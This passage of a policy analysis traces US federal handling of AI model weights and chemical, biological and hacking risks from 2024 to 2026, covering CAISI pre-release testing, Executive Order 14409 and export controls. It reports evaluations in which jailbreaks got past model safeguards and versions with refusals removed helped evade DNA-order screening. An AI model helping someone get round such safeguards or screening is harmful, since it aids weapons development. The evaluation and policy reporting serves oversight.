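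The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which revoked the 2023 AI order on Trump's first day, does not list NSM-25 among its revocations. It gave the national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. Three days later, Executive Order 14179 began a review of work under the 2023 order. That review presumably covered NSM-25 too. FedScoop reported that the status of some of the work under the 2023 order remained uncertain.

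The repeal also made it unclear whether many of the memorandum's definitions still applied, including that of a dual-use foundation model, because the memorandum took them from the revoked order. A lawyer could reasonably argue that they survived as part of the memorandum.

NSM-25 formally stayed in force for more than sixteen months under Trump. It is hard to know how much this mattered in practice because, as Shaw noted, a president can informally tell agencies to stop carrying out a memorandum without rescinding it. Trump ended NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" it "and associated guidance". The new memorandum's public text does not mention CBRN weapons or model weights.

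In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, the former national security official Horowitz sees more continuity than change in policy for national security agencies. Nguyen, also a former national security official, contrasts Biden's voluntary testing through a civilian body with Trump's plan to bring testing inside those agencies and make assurance a term of their contracts. Nguyen's contrast is accurate, but the two kinds of testing have different purposes. NSPM-11 mostly addresses whether AI that the agencies use will work reliably and securely. The institute tested what somebody might do with a model, and NSM-25 expressly left the evaluation of systems for national security use to the agencies that wanted them.

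The rescission removed the presidential instruction to test for chemical and biological weapons, but CAISI could continue testing under its agreements with companies. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with those three companies, made in May 2026, the month before the rescission, provided for tests in classified environments. The parties had renegotiated earlier voluntary agreements to support Trump's AI Action Plan, so the new ones did not depend on Biden's memorandum.

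## 2024 to 2026: federal chemical and biological tests with no duty to secure the weights

CAISI's testing began with separate agreements it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, shortly before Biden's memorandum, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get each company's major new models before and after release, and planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement doesn't mention weapons or the protection of weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements, which were memoranda of understanding, as not legally binding.

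The institute could get weapons expertise from TRAINS, the interagency taskforce that it set up in November 2024 and chaired. NIST expected the members to develop tests together and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become CAISI. In it, Lutnick complained that people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The testing work changed less than his complaint suggests. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits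 nuclear and radiological weapons, which the 2024 memorandum had assigned to the Energy Department. CAISI was also told to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which meant defending the interests of companies whose products it tested.

The centre had changed its name again by October 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost exactly the same duties under the new name.

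On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, experts from across government may join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

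A version without safeguards is roughly what a thief would have after removing the refusals from a stolen copy. But nothing NIST has published about the agreements requires a company to protect its weights. According to the announcement, the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so each company decides what to do about a bad result.

### Two tests in late 2024

CAISI appears to have published detailed biology results for only two American models, both when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It worked with its British counterpart, UK AISI, to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. Neither report measures skill in chemistry, and UK AISI withheld its own biology findings.

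The American testers used LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical research work. They chose five of its eight question sets, 1,166 questions in all, and compared the models with PhD-level experts who had answered the same kinds of question.

| Subject of the questions | Number | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA and protein sequences | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker |
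| Multi-step DNA cloning | 33 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| Figures in research papers | 181 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| Tables in research papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |

The testers let the models write and run short programs for the sequence and cloning questions, because the human experts could use outside tools. This made a large difference on the sequence questions, where Sonnet outscored the experts only when it had tools. The experts, unlike the models, could also skip questions, so the testers gave each skipped question the score of a random guess.

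The results are less precise for subjects with fewer questions. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report the uncertainty in the Sonnet scores as a standard error, which is the spread of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error is about 2 percentage points on 600 questions and nearly 9 on 33. Cloning, one of the three subjects that the testers considered most relevant to biological risk, has by far the fewest questions.

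The o1 test showed how much a score depends on how testers ask the questions. On cloning, o1 scored below the experts when it answered each question once, but matched them when the testers ran it 20 times and took its most common answer. A thief with a copy of the weights can repeat a question as often as their chips allow. Multiple choice made the models look better than they were. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) turned 200 of the sequence questions into open-ended questions, and o1 generally did worse on them. Many of its wrong answers were very close, such as 380 where the right length was 379.

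Both tests covered ordinary research skills. The Sonnet report says the testers did not examine knowledge of biological weapons, and both reports warn against treating the results as a verdict on whether a model is safe to release. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology in the o1 test, but the institute was still uncertain what the scores meant for real-world risk. The published evidence gave officials no strong reason to treat either model's weights as a weapons hazard, though it couldn't rule one out.

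US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* found that publicly available jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, so there was also less reason to steal the weights at the time.

### What CAISI tests in Chinese models

Most of what CAISI has published since then concerns Chinese models with open weights, and little of it concerns weapons. In late 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software, science, mathematics and censorship. The following spring, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Both evaluations included difficult academic questions in biology and chemistry, but a model can do well on those without being much help in a laboratory. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

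CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, on a private set of sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were right, so a model could score as fully compliant by describing a procedure that would never work.

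CAISI (2026) points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards. The compliance scores are therefore only a lower bound on misuse. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals removed, although it had already downloaded the weights and would not have needed permission to modify them. It had asked American developers for something similar.

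That test would have been useful for deciding how well to guard American models, because a weapon maker gains little by stealing a closed model if the best open one is nearly as good at hazardous biology. CAISI has published such comparisons for general ability and for hacking, but not for weapons-related biology. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models overall. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as one Anthropic had released four months earlier.

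This programme produced its first chemistry benchmark, DualChem, only in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. Scale AI built it under a research agreement signed with the federal centre in February 2025, and government experts advised on which subjects to cover. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, explains that it tests whether models give help when the same answer could serve honest research or an attack, and whether they recognise harmful intent. DualChem therefore mostly measures safeguards, and a model's ability to recognise harmful intent does not prevent misuse once a thief has removed its refusals.

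### From a high score to a working laboratory

A model that scores poorly on a biology test is unlikely to guide somebody through the laboratory work. A high score is harder to interpret, because even if the model can answer correctly, its user may ask the wrong question, misread the reply or contaminate the sample. The American testers recognised this in 2024 and called for human uplift studies, in which people carry out practical laboratory tasks with a model's help.

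*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports a trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is much better evidence about novices than any multiple-choice test, and it counts against the view that the models of that time had already made laboratory work easy for beginners.

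A finding of "no significant difference" does not rule out a moderate effect. If the 153 people were split into two roughly equal groups, with success rates near 50% on a given task, the gap between the groups would have to reach about 16 percentage points to pass the usual test of significance. A trial of this size would probably miss an improvement from 50% to 60%, which would be worrying if the task were a step towards a weapon.

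The trial's results also don't cover experts, the people a foreign weapons programme employs. The models it used were well over a year old by the end of 2026.

The strongest recent evidence on a current model comes from outside the government. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in October and November 2026, before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version with its biological filters switched off scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work with viruses, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score was nearly the same on a newer version of the test designed to resist shortcuts. SecureBio excluded refused questions, so these figures measure what the model knows, not what an ordinary customer could get from it.

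SecureBio also gave the model long tasks to do by itself. One was to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers describing them. A version of the model without biological safeguards achieved between 78% and 107% of the published performance, depending on the tool. A person with a strong general model may therefore be able to recreate some of the small specialised models that fall below every compute threshold, even if they could not build them alone.

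None of this measures uplift directly, and nobody seems to have published a trial like Hong's with a model this capable. But the scores weaken the reassuring interpretation of the 2026 trial that AI models only repeat what a competent biologist already knows. A model that scores nearly three times as high as experts on hard practical questions could plausibly help trained people too, at least outside their own speciality, and that would make it attractive to a state weapons programme.

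NIST is still working out how to measure uplift consistently. In November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft guide, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term in the centre's new name). The comment period runs until 22 February 2027, so for the first two years of testing there was no agreed federal method for measuring uplift, the main concern of the 2023 order.

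### Better safeguards make the weights more worth stealing

A comparison in SecureBio's report shows what a thief would gain by stealing the weights. In one test, SecureBio asked versions of GPT-6.2 Astra to help get around the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. Every version with the full safeguards refused every request, while the version without safeguards scored 69.8%.

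In late 2024 a customer with a jailbreak could get past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases, so a stolen copy would have given a weapon maker little extra help. If customers now get no help with a task like this, and the model without safeguards completes it more than two-thirds of the time, the safeguards are blocking a real ability that a thief could gain. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because SecureBio warns that a determined customer might still jailbreak the filters, and a thief would get the production weights and have to train away the refusals first. Even so, the more a developer relies on safeguards to make a dangerous model safe to sell, the more harm the theft of its weights would cause.

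According to the same report, SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with its separate filters off, refused only 2.1% of the requests about DNA screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same conditions. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November, including one that refused every request without the filters. This change was useful against jailbreaks, but it would mostly just delay a thief, who could train the refusals out of the stolen weights.

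### Calder gets a bad result

Suppose Calder gives CAISI a version of its model without safeguards in late 2026, and the testers conclude that the model would give beginners serious help with a biological weapon. CAISI would presumably tell Calder before the release, as the institute told Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Any experts from other agencies who took part would also know. Until June 2026, the institute would also have had to inform the national security adviser, but Trump rescinded the memorandum that required this. The agreements are not public, so they may contain another rule about who is told about a dangerous result.

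Officials could then ask Calder to do almost anything, such as improve the refusals, delay the release, delete the copy on the office server or let fewer employees read the files. Calder might well agree to all of it, particularly if it hopes to sell to the government.

If Calder declines, CAISI has no power to compel it. It cannot fine the company, stop the release or send an inspector to the server. The voluntary framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 would not help much either. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework concerns hacking, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published it.

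The Bureau of Industry and Security, in the same department, does have legal powers. It could question Calder under the Defense Production Act, or send an is-informed letter that restricts foreign access to the model, as it did to Anthropic over hacking. Such a letter might frighten Calder into taking security seriously. But the bureau would be applying an export rule to a problem with an office server in the United States, and an American employee with a grudge could still copy the file.

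### Companies that set the rule themselves

Some developers have written their own rules for securing the weights of models with dangerous CBRN capability, which the federal government has not done. Anthropic's policy requires AI Safety Level 3 protections for a model that could seriously help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. In May 2025 the company activated that level for Claude Opus 4, describing the step as precautionary, because it could not rule out that the model could give such help.

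The third level has measures to stop the model from helping with certain CBRN tasks and a security standard that makes the weights harder to steal. The standard included a requirement that a second person approve access to the weights, and limits on how fast data could leave the company's network. Because the weights are such a large file, these limits give security staff more time to notice somebody copying them.

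Under a policy like this, Calder's test result would require removing the office copy of the weights, and an engineer would need a colleague's approval to read them.

Anthropic aimed the standard at criminals, terrorist groups and most other non-state attackers. It did not promise to keep out a state that targeted the company specifically. That level of protection reasonably fits a finding about beginners, but it would be inadequate if a state stole the model and then lost control of it, or if the next model turned out to help experts.

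OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also call for stronger security when models have dangerous capabilities, including in biology. These policies give federal tests an influence that federal law does not. If CAISI tells a company that its model has reached a capability threshold in the company's own policy, the company is supposed to tighten its security, and employees who want this have a better argument for it.

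This arrangement is weak because the company decides where the line is, judges whether its model has crossed it and can rewrite the policy later. When Anthropic had doubts about Opus 4, it chose more security. A company that was behind its competitors and short of money could decide that the same ambiguous results proved nothing. Calder has never adopted such a policy, so it would not have to explain that decision.

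### Whether a binding duty would drive companies away

Lutnick objected to regulation mainly because it holds back innovation. The practical case for voluntary testing gives more weight to the danger. Companies share less when a bad result can cost them money. A law can require them to provide early access and a version without safeguards, but it can't easily make their engineers helpful, so the government might end up knowing less about the most dangerous models.

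The GPT-6.2 Astra test is decent evidence for this. OpenAI gave SecureBio a model with no biological safeguards, suggested ways to draw out its full abilities, and supplied a corrected version a week after hearing about a weakness. It would probably have moved more slowly if each finding had started a legal process. But the quick repair to the refusals is only weak evidence that companies would volunteer for better security. Teaching a model to refuse a type of request is little work for a company that routinely trains models, whereas reorganising how hundreds of employees work with the weights is far more work and slows down research.

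The better reply is that the argument applies only if the duty to strengthen security depends on a bad result in a voluntary test, which gives a company a strong reason to avoid the test. Congress could instead require every developer above a compute threshold to meet a basic standard, whether or not it had worked with CAISI. Calder would then gain nothing by avoiding the test, because it would have to remove the office copy either way. Only the stricter and more expensive protections would need to depend on evidence about weapons, and the law could make the tests that provide this evidence compulsory.

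If tests were compulsory, CAISI would probably lose some of the informal help it gets now, though the loss may be smaller than developers suggest. Developers already frequently give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, so it knows what to ask for, and a rule could require that access. Developers would also have a reason to help the testers if a sloppy test might overstate the danger.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) goes too far when it complains that safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors", because CAISI's tests are neither. But CAISI keeps most of its results to itself, which leaves people outside the government in much the position that the paper describes. The Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to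 accept what AI systems produce on trust in an institution alone, without verifiable evidence.

The case for voluntary cooperation also lacks public evidence. Its defenders can point to more than 40 evaluations, but no public record shows that any developer strengthened the security of its weights because of one. This may have happened several times. If so, publishing even a count, without naming the companies or describing their defences, would support the voluntary approach better than arguments about incentives do.

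## July 2025 to December 2026: from the AI Action Plan to a trigger based on cyber capability

The Trump administration published its own AI policy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, on 23 July 2025, six months after repealing Biden's order. The plan, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), still warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. Of these two risks, the executive order on the most capable models that President Trump signed in June 2026 covered only cyberattacks.

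### Weapons, theft and data centres in the Action Plan

The AI Action Plan nowhere makes a model's weapons capability a reason to protect its weights. The first of its three parts, on innovation, discusses protecting AI companies from theft. The second, on infrastructure, discusses secure data centres, and the third, on diplomacy, discusses testing models for weapons risk.

The plan recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier systems in partnership with their developers, with help from agencies that have expertise in CBRNE weapons and hacking. According to the plan, because American models lead the world, their risks are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". For example, if a test shows that an American model can help someone make a pathogen, a Chinese model may be able to do the same next year. Someone who stole the American model's weights would have that ability immediately,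 so the same reasoning supports guarding the weights, but the plan doesn't make that argument.

In its guide to the AI Action Plan, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security welcomed the plan's item on testing. It also noted that specialised biological models pose different risks from the large language models that make up most frontier systems. A testing programme for frontier systems would mostly miss the specialised models.

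The passage on theft recommends only that defence, homeland security and intelligence officials, together with CAISI, work with leading developers to help them protect "AI innovations" from hackers, insiders and other threats. Those innovations presumably include weights, but the plan doesn't list them. Apart from the term "open-weight", it mentions weights only once, to point out that academic researchers often need access to them.

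The plan's strictest security requirement is that data centres for the military and intelligence agencies resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is roughly the highest of the five security levels RAND described. The plan justifies this requirement by the secrecy of the government's data and doesn't mention what the models could do. A company could run one copy of its model in such a data centre and keep another in an ordinary one, where it would presumably be easier to steal.

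The plan lists all of these items under "Recommended Policy Actions", and none binds a company by itself. That includes the firmest item on biosecurity, which keeps the 2023 order's link between research funding and DNA screening but calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The plan proposes nothing comparable for AI developers, who would get help with their security only if they chose to cooperate.

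The plan also leaves the decision to publish weights "fundamentally up to the developer", with no exception for a model that could help with weapons.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

The next major step was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with advanced cyber capabilities. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the White House planned to release the order on 21 May at a ceremony with technology executives, but withdrew it at the last minute because the president and senior advisers had concerns and some executives opposed it. A leaked draft had provided for 90 days of government access to new models, while the signed version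 provides for up to 30.

The order, printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days to design a process in which officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which could be well before the public does.

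This arrangement is meant to let defenders, such as banks and power companies, use a model to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers get a similar model. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. It directed homeland security officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

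In the order's statement of policy, the government promises to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but the rest of the order does little about stolen models. It directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Stealing a model's weights without using AI is already a crime, but it would not fall under this priority. The order does not require developers to secure their weights or report how they do so.

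The order mentions insider risk once, as one of the subjects that conditions on the government's access to a covered model should address. Suppose Calder's model is very good at hacking and Calder gives the government access to it. Calder could reasonably insist that officials vet everyone who handles the model, but it could still keep its own spare copy on the office server.

The licensing clause is also narrow. It states that nothing in "this section" authorizes compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models, but it doesn't stop agencies from using their powers under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models. This didn't contradict the order's text, though it may have conflicted with its spirit.

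### The definitions of 2023 and 2026

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Dual-use foundation model | Covered frontier model |
| Danger | Serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety; examples are CBRN weapons, hacking and escape from human control | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Threshold | Published definition, with compute thresholds for reporting | Classified |
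| Who applies it first | The company | The director of the NSA |
| Safeguards | A model counts even if it has them | Not addressed in the public text |
| Consequence | Compulsory reports, including on weight security | Voluntary access for the government |

The 2026 order kept only hacking from the 2023 definition's three examples. It also dropped the words about easy modification, which had made the 2023 definition a test of what a thief could do with the weights. The classified tests may well examine models without their refusals, but the order does not require that.

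The new approach is better in one respect, because a test with a fixed passing score at least gives an answer, whereas the 2023 definition depended on undefined words such as "substantially" and "easily". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark for when a model becomes dangerous is a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order was. But the score is secret, so outsiders can't check it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation.

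The CBRN example does not appear elsewhere in the order. Federal work on chemical and biological weapons continued under CAISI's voluntary agreements, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggested that assessments under the new order might build on CAISI's. The order names the head of NIST only as someone to consult. It does not name the Department of Energy, though officials may involve other agencies where appropriate.

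A hacking threshold will probably cover many of the models that could help with weapons, but only because the most capable general models tend to be good at both. It would not cover Calder's model if that model were outstanding at biology but mediocre at hacking, and it would never cover a specialised tool such as Evo 2, which can't hack anything. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, asked the government to consider CBRN capability as well as hacking when deciding which models to cover.

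### What the June memorandum adds

Trump's national security memorandum, NSPM-11, came three days after the order and deals more directly with protecting AI companies. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the country's most advanced AI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) says the memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. That is the aim, but the programme is voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes.

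The White House text suggests that agencies could share intelligence about threats, improve the security of data centres, help companies vet their staff, run joint exercises that simulate attacks, and carry out security research that companies can't do alone. Help with vetting could be especially valuable against insiders, because companies can't see the intelligence files that might show an applicant's ties to a foreign intelligence service. The memorandum compares the technical support to what defence contractors receive.

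The only specific threat to AI technology named in this passage is "malicious distillation attacks", which can copy much of a rival model's skill without access to its weights. But for CBRN risk, distillation should usually be less dangerous than stealing the weights, because someone who collects answers through the public product still has to get past its safeguards.

The public texts of the two presidents' memoranda also give intelligence agencies different priorities. Biden's called for better intelligence on foreign threats to American AI companies, while Trump's directs the agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI that threatens the United States. A classified annex, due in early September, may cover theft in more detail.

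NSPM-11's only sanction is that agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Those policies include security measures to protect the confidentiality of AI systems that national security agencies use. A supplier that kept leaving such a system unprotected could in principle lose its contracts. The sanction wouldn't depend on whether the model could help with weapons, and it wouldn't affect a company that sold nothing to these agencies.

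### The framework nobody has published

Officials finished the voluntary framework for covered models around the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not release it. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Axios reported that the threshold is classified too. The framework itself is unclassified, but a White House official told Axios that this didn't mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported confirmation that the framework was final, but gave no details of its contents.

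Some companies know more about the framework than the public does. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and the White House invited companies to a meeting about the final version on 4 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that developers of open-source models had largely been left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the document published. The complaint about unfair advantage is reasonable, because a company that knows how the review works can plan its releases around it, while a smaller competitor may find out only when its model is nearly finished.

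*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) is the most detailed report on which models the framework covers. Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it would focus on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models. The sources were anonymous and the text could have changed since, so the report is good evidence of what companies heard in August but not proof of what the framework requires.

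The exemption is understandable, since open models were less capable than the best closed ones and a voluntary American review would have had little influence over Chinese developers. But CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 suggested that open models were only about four months behind in hacking. If that gap persists, defenders will have only a short head start.

There is no public sign that the framework includes biology. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) describes the tests as measuring hacking capabilities, and the POLITICO report is also about vetting cybersecurity risks. The order asks for a threshold based on cyber capabilities, so officials would have had to go beyond their instructions to add another. They might still use the 30 days to run biological tests on a covered model if the developer agreed, but it would be strange to choose models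 for biological tests by their hacking scores.

Staffing may matter as much as the text. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* put CAISI's full-time staff at 20 to 30 and reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had shrunk from 3,400 people to 2,200. A small group that has to assess a new model's hacking abilities within a month will have less time for chemistry and biology.

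The framework was still secret in the autumn. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, and whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments. The last question affects how models are tested for weapons capability, because CAISI ran its early biology tests jointly with its British counterpart. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have added CBRN capability to the threshold.

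### Whether "voluntary" means licensing

Critics from different political camps argue that companies now need the government's permission to release a leading model. In late June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by a right-leaning technology think tank, called the arrangement a de facto system of involuntary licensing. The Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion after the framework was finished. (Conner wrote both its article and the October one, so they count as one voice.)

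Their evidence is mainly two episodes. In the first, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. In the second, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. It also points out that the regulation in Biden's order, which Trump had condemned as a threat to innovation, was small by comparison.

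Just Security published a different reading, which emphasises that the order twice describes its programmes as voluntary. To create compulsory licensing lawfully, the administration would have had to rely on an existing statute, which the order doesn't do, or get a new one from Congress. On this view, courts would quickly stop any attempt to run such a system without a plausible legal basis.

Just Security is probably right about the law, but its argument doesn't cover a company that gives in without going to court. A developer can lose more from a few weeks without customers than from a limited launch, so it has good reason to agree to a request it could lawfully refuse. The critics are therefore right that the government had real power over releases in the summer of 2026. But "licensing" seems the wrong word, because a licensing system normally has published criteria, a formal decision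 and a way to appeal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* complains that these were missing, since the government could suspend a company's main product under criteria the public had never seen. Both episodes also took place before officials finished the framework, so they are evidence of the government's leverage but not much evidence of what the framework contains.

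This sort of leverage could improve weight security, since Anthropic made security commitments before Commerce lifted its restrictions. But officials have used it over hacking, and the public rules do not require them to use it when a model can help with a biological weapon. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argued in October that voluntary safeguards are not enough for AI and biology, and called for clear triggers for action before a crisis. The government has had such a trigger for hacking since August, although it is secret.

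### Why hacking displaced weapons

The best-supported explanation for the order is that a model showed alarming hacking abilities shortly before officials wrote it. The Center for American Progress states that Mythos triggered it. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the American lead in AI. Reuters reported that officials finished the framework days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Those disclosures gave officials more reason to worry, but they came too late to explain the order.

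Mythos explains why the order covers hacking, but not why it leaves out CBRN weapons, which the Action Plan had listed alongside cyberattacks less than a year before. Officials may have thought that CAISI's agreements, the latest of them from early May, already dealt with these weapons. The timing fits, but no official seems to have given this reason. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) suggested that similar mechanisms for CBRNE could follow as models develop, which would make the omission temporary.

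The order's method also suits hacking much better than CBRN weapons. Thirty days with a model that finds software flaws can be long enough to write patches and for a utility to install them, but it is too short to develop a vaccine against a pathogen a model could design and distribute that vaccine to the public. Hacking is also easier to test, because a program can check whether an attack on a practice computer worked, while a realistic biology test needs people, a laboratory and months of work. Neither reason appears in the order, but its provisions on patches, partners and defensive tools make the first quite plausible.

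CSIS interprets the cut from 90 days to 30 as a probable compromise within the government, and the victory of those who want fast AI development helps explain why the programme is voluntary. But the last-minute dispute in May probably didn't remove a CBRN provision, because CSIS found the final order otherwise largely similar to the leaked draft. Officials could have decided earlier to leave out such a provision.

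The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. This fits the change in tone between the two administrations. It fits CBRN policy less well, because CBRN was already a national security concern in 2023 and the Action Plan also places it under national security. It also fits the 2026 order poorly in one respect, since the order does more to protect computer networks from AI than to protect AI from theft.

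None of these sources claims that officials stopped worrying about biology because the danger had shrunk. The February 2026 laboratory trial, in which AI made no significant difference to novices, might have reassured them, but CAISI's May agreements still provided for biological testing. By November, SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra gave more reason for concern than the evidence available when Trump signed the order.

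For protecting weights, a trigger based on hacking has one advantage over the 2023 CBRN example, which concerned help for beginners. Foreign intelligence services already employ hackers, so they could immediately use a model that finds and exploits software flaws. A test for such models therefore identifies some of the weights that the most capable thieves want most, and it would be a sound basis for requiring strong security. But the 2026 order uses the test only to decide which models the government may ask to see early.

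## January 2025 to June 2026: export controls on model weights

Export law has come closer than any other federal law to making companies secure their model weights, because the government can make security a condition of exporting them. In its last days in office, the Biden administration used this power to set security requirements for copies of weights that developers kept abroad.

Copying a file to a server in another country counts as an export, like shipping a machine there. Whether an export needs a licence depends largely on whether the Commerce Control List has an entry for the item. No entry named model weights until January 2025.

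### Entry 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with advanced chips but also added an export control entry for model weights, 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning. The bureau singled out weights because a foreign government that copied a model's architecture and code could not use them without the weights.

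| Who would get the weights | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| A company based in the United States or one of 18 listed allies, operating anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China | No licence, if the recipient had certain security measures |
| A company based elsewhere | A licence, which the bureau would normally refuse unless the weights were going to a listed country |
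| A foreigner in the United States working for an American company or one from a listed ally | No licence |
| A customer using the model over the internet | No new restriction |

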